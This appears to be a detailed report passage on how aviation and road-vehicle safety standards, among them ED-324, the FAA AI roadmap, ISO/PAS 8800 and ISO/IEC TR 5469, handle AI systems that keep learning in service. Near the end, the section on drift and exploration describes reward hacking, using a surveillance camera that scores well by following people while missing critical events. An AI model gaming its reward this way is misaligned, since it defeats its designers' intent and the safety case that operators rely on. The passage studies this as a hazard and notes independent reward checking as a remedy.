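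Development then follows much the same sequence as in EASA's guidance, drawn as a W. The first V runs from requirements and data to a trained and verified model, and the second from that model to its verified implementation in hardware and software. Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart worked through the first V for an imaginary military system in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. Their example shows how closely the evidence is tied to one set of parameters.

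The system helps a tanker refuel other aircraft in flight. Cameras on the tanker film the receiving aircraft, and a neural network draws a box around it in each image. The network has to recognise F-15s and F-16s over sea and desert, under clear and cloudy skies. Its assurance level is DAL D, which is well within the cap.

One requirement concerns the accuracy of the boxes. Engineers compare the predicted box A with the correct box B by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union:

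IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not touch. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold t. For each threshold, the engineers calculate the average precision, AP, which is high if the network finds most of the aircraft and raises few false alarms. They do this for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and take the mean, here written with the parameters θ to show what it depends on:

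mAP(θ) = [AP₀.₅₀(θ) + AP₀.₅₅(θ) + … + AP₀.₉₅(θ)] / 10

The network meets the requirement if mAP(θ) is at least the specified minimum on a designated test dataset. If the network changes its parameters from θ₀ to θ₁ in service, the engineers have measured mAP(θ₀) but not mAP(θ₁). A small change in the parameters may well make little difference, but the engineers would have to run the test again to show that the network still met the requirement.

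The data requirements would be harder to maintain in service. In the Airbus example, 30% of the training images must show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% no receiving aircraft. The images must also be split equally among cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons. An online learner would train on whatever images its tanker collected. A month of refuelling F-16s on sunny mornings would upset all these proportions, and nobody would have marked the correct boxes on the new images.

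The second V also depends on a fixed model, because engineers have to show that the model keeps its performance when they move it from the training computers to the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues explained that engineers can check this only after they have put the hardware and software together. The trained model in the laboratory serves as the reference. An online learner would drift away from that reference once it entered service, so the comparison could no longer distinguish a faulty installation from successful learning.

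Gabreau and colleagues described in 2021 how the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee derived its objectives. Members first mapped the development steps and listed the errors that could enter at each one. They then worked out the worst credible effect of each error on the model. If that effect could compromise safety, they would write an objective to prevent or detect the error, with stricter objectives at higher assurance levels.

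This method finds errors made during development, but an online learner can acquire new ones afterwards, for example by training on images from a camera that has slipped out of alignment. The committee would have to repeat the analysis for learning in service, where there may be no engineer to inspect the data or reject a bad result. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* states that the development life cycle is to form the core of the standard, so including online learning would probably require much more than deleting "non-adaptive" from the scope.

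### A delayed first issue and an open second one

SAE's first ballot on the draft closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's 45-day public consultation that summer also drew extensive comments from across the industry. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

The standard missed the June date. EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, already gave the third quarter as the target. The working group's web page gives a later date, listing ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page is undated, but it lists the group's next meeting for 7 December 2026. Whether SAE held the second ballot in March is unconfirmed.

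| Date of the schedule | Planned publication of issue 1 |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2022 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| June 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Undated (working group's web page) | 31 December 2026 |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA was worried that the delayed standard would come too late to support its rulemaking under the AI Act. Each postponement of issue 1 also pushes back the earliest date the committee could start work on online learning, because it will not consider the subject until the standard is published.

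Issue 2 of the standard may not cover online learning either. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE said that it would cover "more ML techniques (such as Reinforcement Learning)". That wording could include online learning, but the committee did not name it. A model trained by reinforcement learning can have fixed parameters in service, so issue 2 could add the technique and still allow only offline learning.

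Issue 2 of the standard is unlikely to cover online learning unless the committee changes its programme. The committee's list of deliverables contains no report on the subject. Reports on human factors and information security are due at the end of 2026, and supporting information and use cases in mid-2027. Before extending the standard to reinforcement learning, the committee is preparing a gap analysis of what the existing text lacks, due in June 2027. If it took the same route with online learning, it would first have to add a gap analysis to its programme and then complete it.

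### Learned and learning AI in the FAA roadmap

One of the seven guiding principles in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is to use different assurance methods for "learned" AI, which is fixed, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA began writing the roadmap in May 2023 and consulted industry twice before releasing it in August 2024, according to a briefing by the FAA (2024).

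The FAA defines learned AI as implementations that are "static in the operating environment". Developers train them offline, and the resulting version goes through safety assurance before use. Learning AI is "dynamic in the operating environment" because the system itself contains a mechanism for learning. The agency avoided the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection.

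In a footnote, the FAA describes the distinction as one between algorithms under their designer's direct control and algorithms that adapt in operation. This matters because the agency relies on designers to take responsibility for their designs, and it insists elsewhere in the roadmap that the designer, never the AI, is accountable for how a system performs. The FAA does not explain how a designer could take responsibility for parameters that a system acquired after delivery, which any method of assuring learning AI would have to do.

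The FAA explains its reasons more fully than the SAE and EUROCAE committee. It considers it impossible to qualify every version of a model that keeps changing, so the assurance "will need to address the learning itself". A system may also adapt in a way that makes it perform worse and become less safe than it was at the start. It may learn something wrong, or something that was true only in unusual circumstances. For example, a runway camera that spends a winter at a snow-covered airport could learn to expect white ground beside every runway, and do worse when it returns to airports with grass.

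According to the agency, a developer could deal with this by building safety assurance into either the operating environment or the learning process. The roadmap gives no examples, but both methods can be illustrated with the runway camera. In the first, an independent navigation system might check each of the camera's estimates during the approach and switch the camera off if the two disagreed. In the second, the camera might calculate new weights after landing, test them on a stored set of approved images, and keep its old weights if the new ones scored worse. Both methods would add functions that also needed approval. The second would also require the stored images to represent all the conditions in which the camera might fly, which is already difficult for a frozen model.

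The FAA also thinks that learning AI may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. But it expects the existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely without prescribing how. EASA drew much the same distinction in its 2020 roadmap.

None of this amounts to a prohibition. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and calls methods for assuring it "a lower priority". Its order of work is as follows:

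- Guidance comes first for learned neural networks in less critical functions, beginning with those whose failure would have only minor effects.
- Methods for highly critical learned AI, harmonised with other authorities, might be possible in three to five years.
- Learning AI will probably stay at the level of "discovery" for more than three years, and further research has to come before any focused work on it.

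The FAA signed the roadmap in July 2024, so the three years end in mid-2027. "More than three years" also sets no deadline, so the agency has not missed one. Its research plan better indicates how low a priority systems that keep learning are. The planned studies include the unexpected behaviour of learned AI, the merits of different training methods and the monitoring of AI during operation. Monitoring could turn out to be useful for systems that keep learning, but no study in the plan is specifically about them.

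The FAA is more open to learning in systems used on the ground. Its survey of existing AI uses describes maintenance systems that compare a real component with a digital model of it and call for preventive work when the two diverge. The agency wrote that AI can make this comparison more thorough, "particularly when the system is allowed to learn over time". This remark is not a policy on approval, but it suggests that the FAA's caution is mainly about systems that operate in flight, whereas EASA limits its guidance to frozen models in maintenance as well.

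### What the FAA has done since

The FAA planned to follow the roadmap with drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo on AI in aircraft certification, scheduled for the end of 2024, and papers recording stable policy on particular uses of AI, scheduled for early 2026. It also planned an advisory circular, which it normally uses to describe an acceptable means of compliance, but set no date for it. It is unconfirmed whether the FAA has issued any of these documents. At the end of September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* web page listed no drafts, but that does not rule out documents the agency had already completed.

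*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, evaluates methods of verifying and validating AI, based on work done between 2021 and 2024. It may inform later policy, but it is not guidance that an applicant could follow. The American aerospace industry association, AIA, has endorsed the FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI. It asked regulators to keep the two clearly separate and to expect that they will need different regulatory approaches.

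The FAA has been developing its position through individual projects. It records the method agreed for a novel design in an issue paper, much as EASA does in a Certification Review Item. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, described an early case from the company. Collins used a small neural network to replace a computationally heavy algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It chose this function because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the assurance level is DAL D.

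Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results showing that the trained network met its requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can demonstrate compliance. All of Collins's evidence describes a network that had finished training. The authors add that the FAA's first approvals will go to models that are "not updated once they are deployed". This is stricter than the FAA's roadmap, which allows a developer to install a retrained version after assuring it.

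The FAA also disagrees with the SAE and EUROCAE committee about what to examine. According to the same three engineers, it is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. These include:

- how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs
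- the expected error in use, and the statistical confidence in the results
- how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA has not proposed that engineers measure a model again whenever its parameters change, although that approach might seem to suit online learning better. It would be difficult to do in flight, because measuring how well the outputs agree with the expected ones requires inputs with known correct answers. A runway camera system could carry a library of labeled images for this purpose, but those images would not show whether the system had learned something wrong from a new airport missing from the library.

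## How ISO/PAS 8800 treats learning in road vehicles

EASA, the FAA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee all state how they treat models that keep learning, but ISO/PAS 8800, the corresponding specification for road vehicles, does not mention online learning in its published scope. Its requirements describe a model that engineers train on prepared data, test and then release, so it most likely assumes offline training without expressly ruling out anything else. In 2026 ISO began work on a series of international standards to succeed it, and the scopes of the first two parts do not mention online learning either.

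### What the specification covers

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in their electrical or electronic parts and are installed in series-production road vehicles. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Its scope excludes mopeds, equipment unique to special vehicles (such as systems for drivers with disabilities), the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, and guidelines for software tools that use AI.

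The PAS adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a defective memory chip that corrupts the camera image and causes a car to miss a stop sign. ISO 21448 covers danger that arises without a fault, as when the camera and neural network both work as designed but the network fails to recognise the sign in fog. Engineers working on the whole vehicle analyse the hazards and decide how dangerous a missed stop sign would be. The PAS covers what the AI then has to achieve.

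ISO 21448 applies only to functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings. ISO says that the PAS, but not ISO 21448, applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, for example. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar case, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The PAS and ISO 26262 were sufficient there because the system has no complex sensors. Manufacturers might well want models like these to keep learning in service, because engines wear and batteries age differently from one car to the next.

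Neither of the older standards would fully cover online learning. A detector might learn from a month of driving on badly lit roads and begin to miss stop signs in daylight. No chip has failed and the learning code has run as written, so this is hardly a fault. It looks more like insufficient performance, but engineers could not have found the weakness before release because it did not yet exist.

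### Where the text could restrict online learning

ISO sells the full specification for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the table of contents, the foreword and the introduction, and national standards bodies reproduce the scope. The clauses on the life cycle, data and operation appear there only as headings. These are the passages most relevant to online learning:

| Place | Wording | Version |
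|---|---|---|
| Scope | "trained AI model" | Published |
| Introduction | "not restricted to specific AI methods" | Published |
| Clause 7.5 | "Iterative development paradigms for AI systems" | Published |
| Clause 14.5 | "Continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument" | Published |
| Clause 14.8.3 | "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment" | Published |
| Annex G.5.2 | "AI model modification" | Draft of August 2024 |

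ISO/PAS 8800 seems to have no scope exclusion for online learning like EASA's. ISO documents normally state the limits of their application in the scope, and this one excludes mopeds there, so an exclusion of online learning would probably appear in the same place. A later clause could still restrict online learning.

ISO states in the introduction that the PAS is not restricted to specific AI methods, as it did in its original proposal for the document. This does not establish whether the PAS allows online learning, because ISO could cover every method and still require a frozen model, as with EASA's list of techniques.

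The scope gives "trained AI model" as an example of an AI element inside the vehicle. The phrase already appeared in the planned scope that Simkin (2021) presented three years before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. It suggests, but only weakly, that training comes before installation, because an online learner is also trained before it enters service.

According to the heading of Clause 14.8.3, engineers retrain the model, validate it again, obtain approval again and only then deploy it. With online learning, the changed model would be running in the car before anyone had validated it. The periodic review in Clause 14.5 also suits a model that stays the same between reviews. If the model changed after every journey, most versions would never be reviewed.

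Annex G.5.2 is harder to interpret. The draft places "AI model modification" directly after a heading on monitoring the environment, so the passage might describe changes made inside the vehicle or changes that engineers make after monitoring reveals a problem. It is unconfirmed whether the published text kept the heading. Annex G is only informative, so it cannot forbid online learning or set binding conditions for it.

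A definition would not restrict online learning either, but it would show that ISO had considered the subject. The PAS takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety terms. Whether the PAS uses "continuous learning" is unconfirmed, but if it does, the term probably means the same as it does in ISO/IEC 22989.

Descriptions by people who know the document also point to offline training. Ramesh (2024), a General Motors engineer taking part in the work, described an early draft in *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*. According to the slides, the PAS supports continuous integration and continuous deployment of machine learning functions, with monitoring and data collection in the field. In software, continuous integration and deployment means releasing small updates often, in this case over the air to cars already on the road. "Continuous" refers to how often engineers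 release a version, and each version can be frozen.

The Taiwanese legal researcher 陳 (2025) writes in *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介*, an introduction to the PAS, that AI systems can learn and adjust themselves, which makes their safety difficult to analyse and verify. That would be a good reason to restrict online learning, but 陳 does not connect it with any restriction in the PAS.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example published by BSI, the British standards body. It sets out the requirements for each phase of development. Hawkins belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for the PAS. One design requirement, apparently from Clause 10 of the published text, is that every AI model "shall be trained using the training dataset". Engineers then evaluate the model on the validation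 dataset. Another design requirement is that engineers identify the differences between the development environment and the environment in which the system will run, and evaluate their effect on safety.

These requirements assume that training takes place during development, on data that engineers have assembled for the purpose. They do not forbid further training in the car, but a manufacturer claiming conformity for an online learner would have to explain how images from the road count as a training dataset and who evaluates the result. The parts of the PAS that are free to read neither explicitly exclude online learning nor conditionally permit it, though the full text of Clause 14 could do either.

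### How the evidence depends on one version of the model

Hawkins's example is a network that finds traffic signs in the video from a self-driving car. The safety requirements begin with the whole vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, here called M, and estimate how many it will meet in that distance, N. The permitted probability of missing any one sign is then

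p = M / N

Hawkins gives no figures for this step. If the car were allowed to miss one sign in 1,000 miles and passed 500 signs over that distance, p would be 0.2%. The requirement for a single video frame can be much looser because the car sees each sign in many frames. In the example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames once the sign is within 80 metres of the car. In each frame without a sign, the probability that the network correctly reports none must be above 99%. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

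Engineers cannot train a network directly on these requirements, so they convert them into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, the same kind of measure as in the Airbus refuelling example. The network must reach it in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

The engineers train many candidate models, keep those that meet the requirements, and choose one by weighing missed signs against false detections. Tests then show that the chosen model, Model 3b, maintains the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. This evidence applies only to Model 3b, even though the same process produced all the candidates. If Model 3b adjusted its weights on the road, it would in effect become another candidate that nobody had selected or tested in haze.

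The life cycle under the PAS begins with the assurance argument and continues through requirements, data, design and testing to operation, as Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) explains. Experience on the road feeds back into development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found in operation among the sources of new safety requirements. The model can therefore improve, but engineers take part in every round. If the model changed in the vehicle, the car would have to test each new set of weights itself, like the runway camera with its stored images, and would have to test them in the complete system.

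Checking the mean average precision alone would not be enough, because it combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. A changed network could still score 0.90 while missing more stop signs if it also raised fewer false alarms. Hawkins's engineers have to justify the link between this score and the three safety requirements. The car would have to test the three requirements separately or establish that the link still held for the new weights.

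Repeated testing creates a further problem. In the example, people who took no part in development create the verification data, so that the test is independent. A car that kept proposing new weights until some of them passed would gradually turn the stored test into part of the training. Some bad updates would also pass by luck. If the test wrongly accepts a bad update 1% of the time and the learner produces one bad update a day, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is

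1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

This simplifies by treating each day's result as independent, but it shows that a test strict enough for four releases a year may be far too weak for a model that changes daily.

Hawkins's engineers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom. They remove signs that British roads do not use, merge rare classes, such as warnings about particular animals, and discard surplus speed limit signs to keep the data balanced. They create artificial images of heavy rain where they have too few. An online learner would undo much of this work. In France, for example, it would start to train on the kind of foreign signs the engineers had removed.

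The data must also contain every feasible combination of the listed conditions. With four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, there are up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. A single car is unlikely to meet more than a fraction of them in a year. A manufacturer could keep the original images in the car and mix them with new ones, but someone would still have to mark the signs in the new images correctly. In the example, trained staff do this by hand, and the engineers check a random sample of their work.

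*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the assurance argument in Clause 8 as an activity that spans the system's whole life cycle, so the argument is meant to change. According to 陳, each new round should build on the argument from the previous one. This works well when models are released as separate versions. If engineers replace a model with its successor, they can keep the requirements for the vehicle, which do not depend on the model's weights, and supply new test results for the new model.

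For an online learner, the engineers' argument would have to cover every model that the learning could produce. They might limit how far the weights could move from those of Model 3b and show that the network met its requirements everywhere within that limit. This would be very difficult for a large network, but the PAS leaves more room to try it than a list of fixed objectives would. ISO considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for every application of AI, so it concentrated on principles for building project-specific arguments. A manufacturer with a convincing argument about the learning process might satisfy Clause 8 and still struggle with the requirements on training data.

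### Learning on the manufacturer's servers

The PAS does not cover the development of AI elements "that are not part of the vehicle". This exclusion depends on where the finished element operates. A sign detector that learned in a data centre and now runs in a car is part of the vehicle, so the PAS covers its development. If the PAS excluded learning on a manufacturer's servers, where engineers train most large networks, its clauses on training data would have very little to apply to.

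The same reasoning applies to a carmaker that keeps training the detector on a server every night. The PAS covers each version the carmaker sends to its cars, so the company could not avoid the testing requirements by calculating the new weights outside the car.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI that stays on a server. For example, a carmaker might use a server-based model to predict icy roads from its fleet's braking data, and its cars might slow down when they receive a warning. The model's development would fall outside the PAS even if the model updated itself with every report. ISO offers the PAS only as a reference for such systems, where no guidance exists for their domain.

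The scope does include the interaction between such a model and the car. ISO's example of a direct effect on safety is object detection by equipment outside the vehicle, and its example of an indirect effect is field monitoring from outside. The car's engineers would therefore have to consider what happens if the ice warnings become unreliable, but the PAS would not require anyone to freeze the model that produces them. This is where the scope most clearly leaves room for online learning. The exclusion applies equally to frozen models on the server, so it does not mean that ISO considers such learning safe.

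### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so it probably also assumes offline training. It is unconfirmed whether the annex discusses learning in service.

*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) describes UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, as designed for vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which do not rely on a human driver. Like the PAS, UL 4600 calls for a reasoned case that the vehicle is safe. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists UL 4600 and the earlier edition of ISO 21448 as standards that explicitly consider vehicle capabilities "incorporating learning". That phrase could mean a frozen neural network or one that learns on the road,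 so it does not show that either standard allows online learning. It is unconfirmed whether UL 4600 sets conditions for online learning.

The question is more pressing for both documents when a car has no driver. A person using driver assistance may notice that the system has begun to miss stop signs, but a driverless car would need another way to detect the change.

### The revision of the PAS

ISO marked the PAS for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. The catalogue of Serbia's national standards institute lists this as stage 90.92. ISO first planned to replace it with further publicly available specifications. One of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, had the same scope as the 2024 document, word for word. ISO abandoned that proposal on 16 March 2026.

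By then ISO had already recorded a proposal for an International Standard on the same subject, which would be more permanent than a PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of the new series as projects. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the general requirements and the safety life cycle. Projects are registered before the committee has a draft to vote on, so the content of both parts is still open. The PAS can remain in force until December 2030 under ISO's six-year limit.

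Neither scope includes or excludes online learning. Part 2 is to set requirements that do not depend on the AI technology or its application, and later parts can refine them for particular methods, such as machine learning. The committee could therefore use Part 1 to define online learning, use Part 2 to set conditions for any system that changes in service, or leave the subject to a later part on machine learning.

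The new scopes also omit the PAS's exclusion of AI developed for use outside the vehicle. They are much shorter than the scope of the PAS, so the committee may have left such details for the full text. If the committee drops the exclusion, a server model that keeps learning from the fleet could come under the same requirements as the models in the cars.

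## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats learning during operation

ISO/PAS 8800 does not mention online learning in its published scope, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with it directly. This cross-industry report on AI in safety systems, published in January 2024, includes a classification table that allows learning in service only where the AI cannot affect a safety function, and only during development everywhere else. However, the table is an example, the report contains no requirements, and another passage is less strict. ISO and IEC are now writing a series of specifications, TS 22440, that will contain requirements, but it is unconfirmed whether they will include this limit.

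### The link to IEC 61508

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, described the forthcoming TR 5469 as the first document to lay down principles for safety-related AI functions. ISO and IEC based it on IEC 61508, which *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) called the basic functional safety standard for all kinds of industry. IEC 61508 covers hardware and software, sets out a safety life cycle and treats failures in terms of probability. The car industry's ISO 26262 adapts it. Aviation has its own standards, so TR 5469 matters less for aircraft than for cars and industrial machines.

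Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. One example of a safety function in TR 5469 is the protective stop on a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate how far away everything in view is. Conventional software turns the estimates into a 3D view and stops the motor if anything is too close.

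IEC 61508 assumes that engineers build software from a written specification, so it suits neural networks poorly, as do aviation's older software methods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the published text of TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It was written to make developers aware of the risks and the available methods. India has since adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

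### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The technology class depends on how far engineers can meet existing safety standards:

- In Class I, they can develop and review the technology with existing standards alone. A simple linear function with parameters set by hand would usually qualify.
- In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
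- In Class III, no known set of methods does so.

One component can contain parts from different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

The usage level depends on what the AI does. The notes to the classification table specify what kind of learning is possible at each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning allowed |
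|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | Offline only |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions, such as a diagnostic function | Offline only |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Offline only |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | Offline only |
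| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Offline only |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Online possible |

The published note reads "Static (offline) (during development) teaching or learning only" for levels A1 to C and "Dynamic (online) teaching or learning possible" for level D.

The limit depends only on the usage level, so it applies even to technology that engineers fully understand. Suppose a distance sensor reads slightly short, and a program corrects each reading x by adding a single learned number b:

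y = x + b

If the program could only adjust b within a range of 5 centimetres either way, engineers could test the system at both ends of the range before approval. The system would be much easier to assure than a network with millions of changing weights. But if the program adjusted b in service as part of the protective stop, it would be learning online at level A1, which the table does not allow. The table allows online learning in all three classes at level D.

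### Where a learning component falls

ISO/IEC TR 5469 places the warehouse robot's depth network at level A1 because it is part of a safety-relevant system that can make automated decisions. It assigns the network to Class II because there are methods to address each property that matters for its safety.

They did not discuss a version of the network that keeps adjusting its weights to its own warehouse, so its place in the scheme has to be inferred. Its role would be the same, so it would still be at level A1, where only offline learning is allowed. It might also move to Class III. The clause on verification and validation applies to Class II systems at levels A1 to C, and the table is based on the assumption that those systems learn offline, so the methods that justify Class II for the frozen network would not automatically justify it for the learning one.

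Even a frozen network's class is debatable. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, regards it as an open question how machine learning subsystems can be verified and validated in safety-critical applications. If so, the boundary between Class II and Class III is uncertain before any learning in service is added. An online learner would have to be verified and validated again after each change, using the same unsettled methods.

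Level D looks more promising for online learning, but it excludes some AI that is separate from the safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives as an example of level C an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a safety function has to act. A route planner that keeps learning which aisles are fastest could therefore belong in level C if its choices change that rate, even though the robot's navigation software is separate from its safety functions.

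Suppose the protective stop fails once in 10,000 demands, and the robot needs it 10 times a day. If p is the probability of failure on each demand and d is the number of demands per day, the expected number of failures per day is

f = d × p = 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001

If a robot's protective stop fails once in 10,000 uses and is needed 10 times a day, it fails once every 1,000 days on average. If the planner then finds a shortcut past a busy packing area and the robot needs the stop 30 times a day, the same stop fails once every 333 days on average, which makes the robot more dangerous.

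By this reasoning, the planner belongs at level C, where it may learn only offline. Its designers might move it to level D by permanently barring it from busy areas and showing that no route it could learn would affect the protective stop. Isolating its software would not be enough, because level D requires both segregation and control of the AI's behaviour. A clearer example of level D would be a system that learns a driver's taste in music on a computer with no connection to the car's controls.

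### The three-stage realisation principle

For AI that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides the system into three stages:

1. acquiring data
2. inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, which includes training
3. processing inputs and generating outputs, which includes inference

Engineers choose desirable properties for each stage, identify the topics that affect those properties and select suitable methods. From these they derive acceptance criteria and use them in an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

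In an automotive example, a car uses a neural network to interpret camera images. One desirable property is that engineers can specify what the network should learn, so they need a policy for labelling the training images. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third also marks a randomly chosen 10% of the images. As with the tanker's network, nobody would be there to label images collected in service.

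Online learning would repeat the first two stages while the third was running. But ISO and IEC intend engineers to identify and confirm the acceptance criteria during development. To extend the principle to online learning, someone would have to decide which criteria the system must check again in service and what it should do if it fails one. Engineers in the robot example are also meant to decide in advance when verification is complete, which is difficult if the model keeps changing, because there is no obvious point at which to end verification.

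### Why learning in service is a problem

ISO and IEC's main reason, given in the introduction, is that if a model keeps improving in service, its behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour". This undermines the verification and validation that demonstrated its safety. The September 2023 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), contained the same passage word for word, but whether it also contained the table's notes on learning is unconfirmed.

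One reason resembles the FAA's concern about qualifying every version of a changing model. ISO and IEC also warn that a model that repeatedly learns from what it observes may overemphasise common situations and neglect rare but critical ones, even if every observation is accurate.

The effect is easy to see in the average error that a learning algorithm tries to reduce. If q is the share of rare cases in the data, then

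L = (1 − q)L_common + qL_rare

Rare cases influence each update in proportion to q. Suppose 10% of the depth network's training images showed people crouching or lying down, but only 0.01% of the images in the warehouse do. If an online learner gave every new image equal weight, these cases would have 1,000 times less influence on it than they had on the original training. It could become better at recognising pallets and worse at recognising an injured worker, while its average error went down.

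To avoid this kind of imbalance in statistical evaluation, TR 5469 suggests including more examples of rare events with serious consequences, so that their frequency in the data reflects the risk. An online learner would need similar protection, but a store of original images would cover only the rare cases that engineers had foreseen.

### How strong the restriction is

The table is the strictest passage on online learning, but ISO and IEC call it an example of a classification. Clause 8.2 is milder. According to it, systems that change their own behaviour can adapt to new conditions and even acquire new functions, but they can also depart from their specification and are difficult to validate. Its conclusion is that such systems are "considered very carefully" before use at levels A to C.

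The table and clause 8.2 do not fit together well. If only offline learning were possible at levels A to C, there would be nothing to consider. Perhaps the table summarizes current good practice and clause 8.2 describes how developers approach exceptions.

TR 5469 treats online learning as a risk factor rather than excluding it from its scope. Its example table in effect advises against online learning wherever the AI could affect a safety function. This is more specific than EASA's scope exclusion because it shows developers where learning in service may be acceptable. It is also weaker than a ban, since a company could depart from the table without breaching anything, though a safety assessor might still ask why.

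### Drift, exploration and reward hacking

Drift is the best argument for online learning in TR 5469. In data drift, the inputs in service come to differ from those used in training, for example because someone has replaced a sensor with a slightly different model. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. ISO and IEC imagine a model that judges whether a worker is far enough from a machine. If the machine later runs faster, a distance that used to be safe may no longer be, although the sensor readings look the same. (The example does not quite match their own definition, in which the inputs change as well.)

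A frozen model cannot correct itself in either case. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that systems should ideally detect drift, distinguish it from noise and adapt to changes over time. It immediately qualifies this apparent support for online learning by adding that the system's designers have to know when an update is safe and how to detect one that has failed. Elsewhere it recommends improving the data and retraining. Where retraining is not feasible, it suggests building the model to estimate correction factors from its inputs, or to allow supervised correction. Calculating a new correction factor for each input need not change the model's parameters, so this suggestion does not necessarily contradict the table.

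The clause on learning from the environment describes two further hazards. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a surveillance camera rewarded for detecting people follows them around and may miss a critical event elsewhere. Engineers have a chance to find this behavior in testing if the model learns it before installation, but not if the model learns it a year after approval. One suggested remedy is to have an independent system check the rewards that the first system claims.

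Safe exploration is difficult because a system that is prevented from doing anything unsafe during training gets little data about unsafe situations, while one that is not may cause harm as it learns. Unlike a frozen controller, one that keeps learning in service may also keep exploring. Even if it chose only one action in 1,000 at random, a controller that acted once a second would take about 86 random actions a day. ISO and IEC consider random exploration especially risky when the controller is still connected to a dangerous process.

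### Changes after deployment

TR 5469 assumes that models will change after deployment, mainly through retraining and updates. It calls for developers to plan the update procedure from the earliest design stages, monitor performance in service and consider intervening if the safety case's assumptions no longer hold. This fits the table if retraining counts as a new round of development.

An annex adapts IEC 61508's methods to AI in Class I. For modifications, it suggests writing a "model change protocol" in advance that sets out what will happen when a change becomes necessary. Possible triggers include anomalies and "explicitly planned continuous changes". The last phrase could cover online learning, but given the table, it seems more likely to mean frequent releases of frozen models. After a change, engineers check the altered software and whatever it affects, and may have to validate the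 whole system again.

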